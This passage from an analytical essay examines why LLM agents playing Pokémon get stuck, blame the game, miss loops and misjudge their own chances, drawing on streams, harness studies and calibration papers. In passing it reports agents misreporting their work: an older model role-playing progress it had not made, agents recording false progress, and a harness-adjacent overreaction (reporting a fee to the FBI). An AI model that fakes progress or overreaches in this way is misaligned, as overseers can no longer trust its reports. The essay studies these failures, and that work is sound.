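All three agents see the same failures and do the arithmetic correctly. They differ only in how skilled they think they are. If the agent in the first row actually fails 90% of its attempts at working puzzles, it will fail its first five attempts on 59% of them and wrongly conclude each time that the game is broken.

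A failure rate of 90% is plausible because these models were bad at things that people find trivial. *Research Notes* describes how all three models had to find the stairs out of the player's bedroom at the start of the game. They usually walked confidently to the bed or a plant, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions until they came across the stairs more or less by accident. Only o3 ever walked straight to the stairs, on one of several tries. A model that judged the room's difficulty from what people write about the game would badly overestimate its own chances.

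These agents keep little of the experience that should correct such an estimate. According to the post, models without a direct memory also have no real sense of how hard a task was. When a puzzle takes them a very long time, they don't realise it, so they don't write down how they solved it. An agent that has forgotten yesterday's 200 failed attempts may start today's puzzle as optimistically as the agent in the first row.

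The agent would be much less likely to blame the game if it allowed for the possibility that it is bad at this kind of puzzle. Suppose it is 99% sure that it fails 20% of the time, but leaves a 1% chance that it fails 90% of the time. After five failures, it should think there is an 82% chance that it is bad at the puzzle, a 4% chance that it was unlucky, and a 14% chance that the puzzle is broken, down from 76% when it was certain of the 20% failure rate.

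Repeating the same attempt adds little evidence, as with the failed searches at Mt. Moon. If the agent in the first row counted five identical failures as one, its belief in a fault would be only 0.5%. Many of Claude's attempts in Cerulean City were repeats, so its failures were much weaker evidence of a fault than the same number of different failures would have been.

A failed step onto open ground is much stronger evidence of a fault in the game than a failed attempt at a maze, because even a poor player rarely fails to take one step. Suspecting a fault was therefore more reasonable on the Cycling Road than in Cerulean City.

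By this calculation, a sensible agent that overestimates its own ability would blame the game, so overconfidence is a possible cause of what viewers saw. But nobody has shown that the models arrive at their complaints through anything like this calculation, and Claude Opus 4.5 pressed switches in the Pokémon Mansion for 112,000 steps, far more failure than an overconfident agent should need before giving up on the game.

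### Repeating what players write

Alternatively, a stuck model may be imitating what stuck players write online, which would not require any estimate of skill. These players often complain that the game is bugged and ask whether they have to start over. One viewer compared Claude to an angry teenager who blames lag after losing a gunfight. Pokémon Red and Blue also have many famous glitches, which fans have documented in detail.

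The reset letter fits this explanation well. Being stuck in a corner doesn't call for a formal letter, but people write them when they want somebody to fix a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted similarly in the vending machine simulation, when it tried to report its daily fee to the FBI. Summify also mentions that an older model, when it could get no further, would role-play progress it hadn't made, which looks more like continuing a story than weighing evidence.

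The location label fits this explanation less well. Ordinary players never see a label read from the game's memory, so a model can't have copied "the location tag is clearly in error" from a forum post about Pokémon. It had to apply the idea of a fault to part of its own harness, though it may have borrowed that idea from programmers, who write a lot about faulty readings.

Even if newer models complain less, that wouldn't show which explanation is right. Better players fail less often, which would reduce complaints under either explanation. Anthropic may also have trained newer models to persist at long tasks, which could suppress complaints whatever their cause.

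The two explanations can also work together. Reading thousands of posts about glitches might raise an agent's initial estimate of the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 5%. An agent that expects to fail half the time would then put that probability at 63% after five failures, compared with 3% in the table for an agent with the same opinion of its own skill.

### How to tell the two apart

The saved-position test proposed for agent panic could be adapted here. The researcher would choose positions where models tend to get stuck in a sound game and count how often the model blames the game. Several changes to the setup would then be informative:

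- The researcher could give the model an accurate record of its own attempts at similar puzzles, for example that it failed nine out of ten. If overconfidence is the cause, the model should blame the game much less often. As a control, other trials could include an equally long record of a different player's failures, since any talk of failure might change the model's tone.
- They could ask the model for its chance of success before it starts. If it is overconfident, it should blame the game soonest on the puzzles that it expected to find easy.
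- They could change the names and graphics so that the model no longer recognises Pokémon. If the complaints become rarer while the puzzles stay just as hard, the model was probably drawing on what people write about this particular game. If they don't, it may still be repeating complaints about games in general.

Another experiment would put a real fault into half of the positions, such as a door that never opens or a delay like the one on the Cycling Road. Suppose the model blames the game in 40% of the faulty positions and 10% of the others. Its complaints would be right 80% of the time, and a person running the agent should look into them. If it complained equally often in both, its complaints would not help that person detect faults.

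The same experiment could measure the downside of the hobbyist's remedy. Telling a model to trust the location label absolutely works well as long as the label is correct. A model told to trust the whole harness absolutely would complain less in positions where the harness works, but it might also stop reporting real faults.

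## Noticing that one is stuck, and knowing when to give up

An agent that blames the game has at least noticed that it is stuck, but in many of the longest loops on the streams, the agent did not seem to notice. An agent that knows it is stuck must also decide whether to keep trying, try something else in the same place, or leave and come back later. Claude Opus 4.5 made the mistake of staying at some obstacles for weeks, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave up on puzzles that it could have solved.

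### What it takes to recognise a loop

To recognise a loop, an agent has to remember its earlier attempts, see that they were really the same attempt, and notice that the results were not what it expected. Summaries and notes can make all three harder.

Suppose an agent is circling a building in search of the entrance. Each lap takes 15 turns, and the agent would give up after ten failed laps. If the harness replaces the detailed record with a summary every 100 turns, the record never contains more than six full laps. A summary such as "searched the area around the gym" is true but leaves out the number of laps, so the agent starts counting again from zero and never gives up.

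A model may not notice that it is stuck if it doesn't use the record of earlier attempts in its context. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little sign of remembering more than the last few messages, although it could still read many older ones. Opus 4.5 usually seemed to remember about the last 15 minutes. At its pace outside Erika's gym, that was around 20 steps, enough to notice several failed attempts to walk through a wall but little more.

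It can also be hard for an agent to see what its failed attempts have in common, which it has to do before it can try something really new. Outside the gym, Opus 4.5 tried to walk through different walls and to use CUT on the roof. Each time, it was looking for a way in through the building itself, when it needed to cut down a tree.

Finally, a note can stop an agent from treating a bad result as a warning. Karten and colleagues describe a loop of 1,003 turns that lasted about three and a half hours on 29 August 2025, while Gemini was playing Yellow Legacy, a modified version of Pokémon Yellow. Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant but kept moving past the right Pokémon in the menu. It deleted its old menu tool, wrote a new one, and added a note to its memory that it must use the new tool and "trust its output". If the tool fails, an agent that follows this note will probably look for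 the mistake somewhere else.

### Counting repetitions outside the model

The harness can also detect loops. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a simple check in which the program asks the user whether to continue after the model makes three identical tool calls in a row. This would catch an agent that keeps pressing the same buttons, but would miss one that alternates between two ladders or circles a gym and stops at a different wall each time.

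*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) describes a broader check for agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated laboratory. After every step, the program updates counters for repeated observations, actions that have no effect, and long walks that keep leading to the same few situations. It calls a critic model only when these counters suggest that the agent is stuck. Gemini's critic in Zhang's harness ran every 25 turns, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

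The big advantage of a counter over a critic is that it doesn't depend on the agent's notes. If Claude wrongly wrote that it had cleared Mt. Moon, a count taken from the game's memory would still show how often it had been in the same cave. But the count has to trigger some action, since Gemini got into loops despite having a visit counter.

Counting repeated actions also doesn't show whether the repetition is useful. Gemini spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon before it beat Misty. Training usually means fighting similar battles in the same area, so a simple counter would probably have flagged it as a loop, even though it was one of Gemini's better decisions. The program could ignore repetition while the team is gaining levels, but then it might miss an agent lost in a cave, which also gains levels by fighting wild Pokémon.

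### What the critics caught and missed

Claude's critic had one clear success, during the third attempt at the game, when it correctly identified that Claude was in a loop at Mt. Moon. Claude then decided to go through the cave and reached Cerulean City. Claude might have got out by luck anyway, but the critic probably helped, because Claude's deliberate blackouts had been cutting short some promising trips.

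Yet the critic had earlier agreed with Claude's mistaken belief that it had already crossed Mt. Moon. The critic would have had to doubt Claude's notes to correct that belief, but it could recognise the loop just from Claude repeatedly blacking out and ending up in the same place, whichever side of the cave that was on. One viewer thought the critic had instructions to look for loops in particular. If so, it may have succeeded because its instructions were about repetition rather than Claude's location.

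Gemini's critic could introduce false beliefs through its unreliable walkthroughs. For example, if a walkthrough described the guard from the remakes, it could include looking for the TEA. The player might then treat the walkthrough as confirmation of its own false memory, even though both came from the same training.

Sharing a context causes a similar problem. A critic that reads "cleared Mt. Moon" in the player's notes has the same reason as the player to believe it. Repeating the review doesn't help much. Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of spotting a false belief, and reviews each stretch of play four times, as Gemini's did. If the reviews were independent, the critic would have a 76% chance of spotting it at least once (1 − 0.7⁴). But if the critic misses it because of a misleading note, it will probably miss it all four times, and the chance stays close to 30%.

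A critic built on the same model can still be useful, at least if the model is good enough. In the automated system that Karten and colleagues tested, a second copy of the model regularly read the recent play and looked for navigation loops, stalled objectives and failed tool calls. It then rewrote the player's instructions, notes and tools. They compared this with a minimal harness on Pokémon Emerald, up to the third gym:

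| Model | Minimal harness | With the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100% of milestones, $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% of milestones | 13% at most |

The figures for Pro are medians for runs in which the second copy started from scratch. The strong model finished more cheaply with the second copy's help, while the weak model made less progress with it. One plausible reason is that a weak model gives bad advice and has trouble using good advice. These results don't show how much of the benefit came from spotting loops, because the second copy also wrote new tools.

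Hershey had removed Claude's critic by the time Opus 4.7 finished the game, but viewers who described the change didn't give an exact date or a reason. Hershey had said early on that he was deliberately keeping the harness simple, so he may have wanted to see what Claude could do without a critic. Since the critic was gone, it can't explain why viewers thought the latest models were better at leaving loops.

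### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

Hershey thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped wrong guesses sooner than its predecessors. According to Engadget, Anthropic had hoped Claude would get better at changing its approach when a plan failed, and saw this happening in the game. Viewers, who were mostly comparing Claude with a human player, saw it get stuck for days.

Claude Opus 4 seemed much more aware of being stuck. The developer wrote in the stream's chat that because Opus 4 kept track of things so much better, it became more distressed when it could not solve a problem. It would know, for example, that it had already spent 100 steps on something, and the developer had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. "Distressed" is the developer's description of what Claude wrote, and doesn't show what was happening inside the model.

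This awareness did not get Claude any further in the game. A model can know that it has spent 100 steps on a problem and still have no better idea to try. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all failed to get past the point in the story that 3.7 Sonnet had reached, although they got there faster.

Viewers saw a bigger change with Opus 4.5, which was better at noticing repetition. In Vermilion City, it walked to the dock after only a few laps, and it quickly got through other places where earlier models had wandered for days or weeks. The change is difficult to quantify, according to the post. Opus 4.5 also had much better vision, which would make it get lost less often even if it were no better at noticing loops.

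Some viewers thought that Opus 4.7, and probably Opus 4.6, left loops faster still. One found Opus 4.7 a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6, but another thought it was especially quick to change tactics when it seemed stuck. Both could be right about different parts of the run. In one boulder puzzle, Opus 4.7 had notes and screenshots showing a switch to the left, but took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder that way.

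These are all impressions. Nobody recorded how many times each model repeated a failed action before trying something different, and the harness changed between models. The runs also went to different places, so a viewer who compared Opus 4.6 in Victory Road with Opus 4.7 in Silph Co. was watching them attempt different puzzles.

Karten and colleagues' race on Pokémon Crystal gives a better comparison for Gemini, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the same harness. In the Olivine Lighthouse, the player has to drop through a pit to move on. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after its safer ideas had all failed, it stepped into one and cleared the lighthouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge from that part of the game. Both models needed to give up the same kind of assumption, but each model had only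 one run.

### Leaving too early and staying too long

Opus 4.7 lost time because it was quick to try something else. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get FLASH, which lights up the cave. The light would help a human player, but Claude's harness already marked the tiles it could walk on, so FLASH made little difference. According to a viewer who followed the run, Opus 4.7 had no more trouble in the tunnel than earlier models and would have done better to stay. It seems to have followed good advice for human players without accounting for what its harness provided.

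The same viewer looked at when Opus 4.7 entered and left each dungeon. It often left a dungeon unfinished, did several other tasks, and then came back to finish it. It could have solved many of these dungeons in a single visit, so the extra walking was wasted. The viewer thought that changing tactics within a puzzle had helped Opus 4.7, but that leaving a puzzle had slowed it down when everything it needed was already there.

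Leaving can also be the right decision. After about four days outside Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 left to do Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. It came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the right tree almost immediately. By then, the record of its failed laps had probably left its context, and it may have approached the gym without assuming there was an open path. It could also have been lucky, as it was elsewhere.

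Opus 4.5 was right to keep searching Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion after viewers had given up on the run, because the CARD KEY and the SECRET KEY were in those buildings. A model that gave up as easily as people do might have left and never returned.

Whether to leave therefore depends on whether the solution is in the current place. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it can solve a puzzle without leaving. If it can, each hour of work has a 5% chance of success. If it can't, it needs something from elsewhere, as when Claude had to help Bill before it could leave Cerulean City to the south. Every hour without success makes this second possibility more likely:

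| Hours without success | Chance that the agent can solve the puzzle without leaving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 34% |
| 60 | 16% |

An agent should leave fairly early if the trip is short, and wait longer if leaving would lose a lot of progress. If it were certain that the solution was inside, the time already spent would never be a reason to leave. However long it had been there, it would expect to need another 20 hours on average, and a trip for something useless would add five more.

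This reasoning only works if the agent records how long it has been trying. Hours spent repeating the same attempt should count for little.

An agent can persist without repeating itself. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini fought each of the Elite Four between 18 and 20 times, and it reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth. Karten and colleagues report that it kept rewriting its battle instructions between attempts. Losing to the same opponent also gave it much clearer evidence of failure than wandering around a cave would have.

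### Can agents tell that they are going to fail?

Controlled studies can test self-assessment more directly, because researchers can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed and then check whether it does. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can run tests to see whether the agent has fixed a software problem, so there is little room for disagreement about the result.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 programming tasks. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models, including 3.7 Sonnet, became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve.

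This fits what viewers saw when 3.7 Sonnet spent hours acting on a wrong guess. An agent that grows more confident while failing has little reason to change its plan. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

Newer models can have the opposite problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 harder programming tasks. A separate copy of each model then estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and again after it was finished. In one version of the final review, they told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates:

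| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the work was finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Opus 4.5's estimates of its chance of success fell sharply during the work, on successful tasks as well as failed ones. The average drop was 46 percentage points on successes and 38 on failures, so a falling estimate wasn't evidence that the model had noticed it was failing. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

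The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another copy of the agent judge it and told that copy to look for signs of confusion. In both studies, the agents' confidence was a poor guide to how well the work was going.

The comparison with the streams is less straightforward. Opus 4.5 was pessimistic in the middle of programming tasks, but on the stream it kept going in the Pokémon Mansion for 112,000 steps. Perhaps nothing prompted it to estimate its chances there. Or it may have doubted itself but continued because it had no other way to get the SECRET KEY. The programming tasks took about 15 minutes at most, so they can't show how a model's confidence changes over several weeks.

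A model can also notice that it is repeating itself without being able to predict whether it will succeed. Opus 4.5 could see that it had walked into the same wall five times without knowing whether it would eventually find the key. Viewers' reports that newer Claude models leave loops sooner are therefore compatible with the poor estimates of success in the studies. If a model becomes doubtful regardless of how well its work is going, it will sometimes leave a real loop and sometimes abandon a puzzle it was about to solve. This would match Opus 4.7's behaviour in the game, but neither study tested Opus 4.7.

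Telling a critic to look for bugs may improve its judgment. All three models gave lower estimates when they had to look for problems. GPT-5.2-Codex only became more pessimistic overall, as its estimates fell about equally for successes and failures. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for failures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Using a critic from another company did not reliably help. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own work higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's work higher than its own. Both were overconfident about the other's work.

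A record of past failures can help an agent decide what to attempt. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming tasks. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline any task. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and kept its earlier results in its context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the tasks, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour.

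Even Claude was not much better at telling which tasks it could solve, and it earned more mainly because it became more cautious. On the streams, a similar record might make an agent less willing to spend a week on one plan, but might also lead it to give up on a puzzle that only needed another day.

Training may improve this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learned to estimate their chance of success in simulated household tasks, with rewards based on whether the whole attempt worked. Their average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success rates, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and they still completed as many tasks. From the first step, the trained agents could recognise which tasks they were likely to fail, but they had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An agent playing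 Pokémon would need that second ability to know whether its current plan for Victory Road was failing, even if it knew that boulder puzzles were hard for it.

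## Separating poor reasoning from poor eyesight, memory and tools

An agent that keeps walking into the same wall may be reasoning badly. It may also be unable to see the wall, have lost the record of its earlier attempts, or lack a tool that would show it the way around. Or it may be remembering a different version of the game. All of these problems occurred on the streams, and they look much the same to a viewer.

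Many viewers blamed the models' eyesight. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggests that vision may have been the main obstacle in spring 2025, and that both models would have done much better if they had fully understood the pictures. If so, their weeks of wandering are weak evidence of how well they reason.

### Play without pictures

Google tested how much Gemini relied on screenshots by removing them, and Gemini did about as well without them. If misreading screenshots had been the main cause of its failures, it should have improved. The test doesn't show that Gemini saw well, because Zhang's harness also described the surroundings in text, which Gemini could have used instead.

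The test can't show how much Gemini would have gained from better eyesight. The text left things out, such as unexplored parts of the map, and a model that understood the pictures might have filled some of these gaps.

Battles give clearer evidence about reasoning, because a program can describe everything the player needs to know in text. GPT-4 was playing from text alone when it showed panic switching in 2024. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble in newer models during a 2025 competition. In battles between agents, weaker models followed a small mistake with more mistakes and lost games they could still have won.

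Karten and colleagues call this panic and say Google observed it too, but Google described a different behavior, in which a model stopped using a tool while its team was weak. Qwen-3-14B repeatedly checked its damage calculations while its time to choose ran out. Qwen models also got stuck on whether Water beats Fire, one of the first things a player learns. Poor eyesight can't explain these failures. However, battles last only 20 to 100 turns, and the paper doesn't count how often the failures happened.

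*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) tested longer play without pictures. An agent wrote a complete list of button presses. A program then replayed the list and reported whether it reached the goal and how many frames it took. The agent could edit the list and try again, usually 200 times.

In one level of a platform game, seven models started from a slow solution of 9,498 frames, and none got below 8,412. When models started from scratch, five of six found solutions 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than their edited ones. They had kept editing a poor solution they could have discarded, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to the ladder it knew best.

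Some caution is reasonable, since one wrong edit can ruin everything after it. But the program kept the best solution so far, so trying a completely new one would have used up only one attempt. In Pokémon Blue, models that started from a run by Claude Opus 5 hardly improved on it, going from 396% of the human record time for the first badge to about 395%.

### The switches in Victory Road

Victory Road seems to be the clearest example of a model failing because of poor eyesight. Its switches are round marks on the cave floor, and when Claude Opus 4.5 got there, viewers concluded that it couldn't see them. Opus 4.6, which replaced it two weeks later, solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many tiles to try them all. It began to doubt that there was a switch, and stayed in the cave for months. Opus 4.7 saw the switches and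 finished the game.

One viewer remembers the Opus 4.6 run differently, saying that the model often noticed the tile and remarked that it looked unusual. It then either took the tile for an item, which it gave little attention, or ruled that out and dismissed the tile as decoration. Occasionally it guessed that the tile was a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but then a ladder distracted it, or it went back to bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

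If you need to push a boulder onto a special tile, the tile that looks different is the obvious candidate. So if this viewer is right, Opus 4.6 mainly failed to draw a simple conclusion. Its memory was also a handicap, because it no longer had pictures of the items it had picked up. A child who has reached Victory Road has picked up dozens of items and knows what they look like.

It is hard to tell the two accounts apart by watching. Suppose an agent has to notice the tile and then realise that it is the switch:

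| | Notices the tile | Realises what it is | Does both | Does both with perfect eyesight | Does both with perfect inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with poor eyesight | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| Agent with poor inference | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Both agents succeed on 9% of their visits, but better eyesight would solve the problem only for the first. Opus 4.7's success doesn't show which agent Opus 4.6 resembled, because the newer model may have improved at both steps. Better eyesight could also make the second step easier, because a button seen as a vague patch can be mistaken for decoration instead of a switch.

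A simple test would be to tell Opus 4.6, through text in the harness, that there is an unusual tile at a certain position, without saying what it is for. If Opus 4.6 still ignored the tile, poor eyesight would not be the explanation.

Opus 4.7 could see the switches in the puzzles but still had trouble with spatial planning. It spent nearly a day on one boulder even though it already knew where the switch was.

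### New tools for Opus 4.7

Hershey changed the harness at the same time, so the new tools may have contributed to Opus 4.7's win. He probably added the zoom tool because earlier models had trouble with the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see those without it. Zooming did help it read the arrows on the spinner tiles in Rocket Hideout.

The longer button sequences may have mattered more. Opus 4.7 could press A several times in one step to get through menus and dialogue. One viewer thinks this helped in Victory Road, where the player keeps having to run from wild Pokémon. Each step takes up room in the context, so fights that take fewer steps leave more room for the puzzle. For example, if the context holds 100 steps and the agent runs from ten wild Pokémon, cutting each fight from eight steps to three increases the room for the puzzle from 20 steps to 70.

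This makes Opus 4.7's step count hard to compare with those of earlier models. A viewer who followed the runs thinks Opus 4.7 probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Hershey may have allowed longer sequences because the newer model could handle them, while an older model might only have made longer mistakes. The obvious way to check would be to run an older model in the new harness, but viewers know of no such run.

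Step counts can mislead even when the harness stays the same, because some models press more buttons per step than others. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes giving several models a tool that could press one to five buttons per call. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 buttons per call. Opus 4.8 never pressed more than three, and a Qwen model pressed only one about 60% of the time.

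### What the model does with its memory

The harness determines how much a model can store, but the model's reasoning affects what it writes down and whether it relies on those notes later. This makes poor memory hard to separate from poor reasoning.

An Anthropic post that qingze cites compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in the second town with 31 files of notes, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a file of lessons from its own failures. The better notes probably helped Opus 4.6 play well, but a model that plays well also has more useful things to write down.

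Good notes could make up for an earlier mistake. In the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 collected SURF but left behind the item it needed to get STRENGTH, even though it had mentioned that item before. It had to return for the item much later, but found the way quickly by following its notes.

Other models relied on notes they should have questioned. In one of qingze's early runs, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. More storage would not have helped, because the sentence was still intact in its notes.

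After that, qingze added a rule to the instructions that the model should treat its notes as past guesses and test any note that it was stuck or that the game had frozen. The rule included a warning that a frozen game is almost never the real explanation.

### One harness, several models

The streams can't show how much the harness matters, because each one combined a different model with a different harness. To make comparisons possible, Karten and colleagues classify Pokémon agents by five features: the game information the harness provides, the model's tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its play, and any special training. In their race, every agent had to beat the first gym leader in Emerald, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while the model was thinking, unlike on the streams.

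Without a harness, even the best models made almost no progress. They wandered around, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations. Programs built for coding agents, such as Claude Code, had tools for reading the game's state and finding paths, but the models using them lost track over thousands of decisions and were often wrong about how far they had got in the game.

The organisers' own harness added long-term plans, a memory of discoveries, and a separate copy of the model that checked whether a goal was really complete. Such a check might have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from wrongly recording that it had cleared Mt. Moon, provided the copy did not rely on the same notes.

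| Player | Time to beat the first gym in Emerald |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys, the fastest entry with a language model in control | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

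These results show that the model and the harness both matter. Models that made no progress without a harness could finish with a good one, but with that same harness Gemini 3 Flash was much faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gap may come from how quickly each model generates text, since the clock kept running while they did so. Heatz had a language model write scripts for each part of the route, then trained small neural networks to copy and improve on them. These networks could act much faster than a language model that reasons before every move.

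Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model and harness. A single run on a stream is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which could take a year.

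Karten and colleagues also describe typical failures of each model family. Claude models followed false information in their context for long periods, Gemini models kept switching between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to bad plans for hours or days. These descriptions are useful, but they aren't backed by counts, and the families overlap. Google reported that Gemini also followed false information in its context, a failure called context poisoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 searched Silph Co. for weeks without revising its assumption about items on the ground.

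Their explanation of panic is also doubtful. They argue that the streamed agents had no way to evaluate their own decisions, so one mistake led to another, and that a critic reduces this problem. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a critic, so if it still panicked, a critic was not enough to prevent panic.

Zhang tested how much the harness mattered by removing parts of it. The Gemini model that finished Pokémon Blue around March 2026 played without the text map, the ready-made tools, or data on which tiles it could walk on. This left it with about as much help as Claude had. But it could write its own programs, so it may have rebuilt some of what Zhang had removed.

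Karten and colleagues presented *Continual Harness*, their paper on the Gemini runs, on Hacker News, where one of them called long play of this kind "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem". By the time Gemini played Crystal, it was doing some of the harness work itself. For example, it wrote truth tables that listed what happens in a puzzle for each combination of switches. Such a table would have been useful to Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion.

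The battle results in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten et al.) only partly support the claim that scale isn't the problem. Without a harness, the small model Gemma3-1B had an estimated 29% chance of beating a random opponent, compared with 71% for Gemini 3 Flash. A harness raised Gemma3-1B's chance to 53%, closing more than half of the gap, but Gemini 3 Flash still did better without one. Battles are far shorter than a full game, so the relative effects of scale and the harness may be different in long play.

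Newer models seem to need less help than those in the 2025 competition. Fujinuma and colleagues ran all their models in OpenCode, a program for coding agents, and had them play Pokémon Blue from screenshots up to the first badge:

| Model | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7 times as long |
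| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 12 times as long |
| Kimi K3 | Did not reach it | – |

Every model used the same harness, so the harness can't explain the differences in this table. They could still come from eyesight as well as reasoning. The results also suggest that programs for coding agents are no longer such a handicap, although Blue is a different game from Emerald and models know it very well.

### Remembering the walkthrough

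Players have written so much about the first Pokémon games that language models know a lot about them before they start playing. Later Claude models mentioned roughly where dungeon exits were, where to find the items that teach moves, and the order of events in the story. They also knew about a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co. But viewers saw little sign that the models remembered solutions to individual puzzles.

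Claude often moved smoothly through the story and then spent weeks in one building. This may be partly because a model can know from walkthroughs which town comes next, but has to work out where it is standing and which switch it has just pressed.

More knowledge doesn't always help an agent, as Gemini's search for the TEA showed. Karten and colleagues found that letting an agent look things up in a Pokémon wiki sometimes made it play worse, because it found contradictory information or applied advice meant for another version of the game. They therefore left the wiki out of their standard harness.

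Prior knowledge also makes Claude Fable 5's run on FireRed harder to interpret. According to the announcement that qingze quotes, earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Finishing it from screenshots alone therefore seems to be good evidence that the newest model can see and navigate without help.

To check, qingze wrote a harness of about 800 lines and ran Fable 5 on a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns it replaced the record of recent play with a summary. It had no map, pathfinder or data from the game's memory. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the run ended at 2,000 turns.

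This independently supports the claim that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, at least up to the first badge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also won that badge, with more help, and then got stuck for weeks further on, so the post goes too far in saying that finishing the game from there is only a question of money. The conditions may also have been easier than the post suggests. It says that the game never paused while the model was thinking, but the game's clock advanced only about 19 minutes during a session of nearly seven hours.

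In the model's reasoning, qingze found that Fable 5 often knew what was coming. On turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel in the next town and bring it back. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. Later, it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. It also used English names such as "Viridian" throughout its notes, although the screen showed only Chinese ones.

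The instructions told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. It partly complied by checking its expectations against the screen, but the instructions couldn't make it forget what it knew. For the same reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have fully played as a newcomer in its second run.

For comparison, qingze ran Fable 5 in the same harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In three attempts from the beginning, it never got across Route 29, the first road in the game. It knew the general plan but much less of the detail than it did for FireRed. From this, qingze concludes that Fable 5 plays well where its memory is detailed, and that eyesight can't explain the difference because it was the same in both games.

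The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because FireRed has clearer graphics than Crystal, so the same eyesight may work better there. The three attempts at Crystal also lasted only 763 turns in total, about 254 each. In FireRed, Fable 5 had crossed the first road by turn 219, so progress in the two games differed less than the final results suggest. The problem on Route 29 was finding a gap in a line of ledges, which a detailed memory of the story would not obviously solve.

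A fairer test would use a modified version of FireRed with the same graphics but a different map, and qingze plans to try this next. If Fable 5 played the new map almost as well, it would be navigating mainly by what it sees. If it kept looking for towns where they are in the original game, it would be relying on its memory of the old map. Fujinuma and colleagues similarly include Tuxemon, a much less documented game of the same kind, alongside Pokémon.

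### Which failures remained

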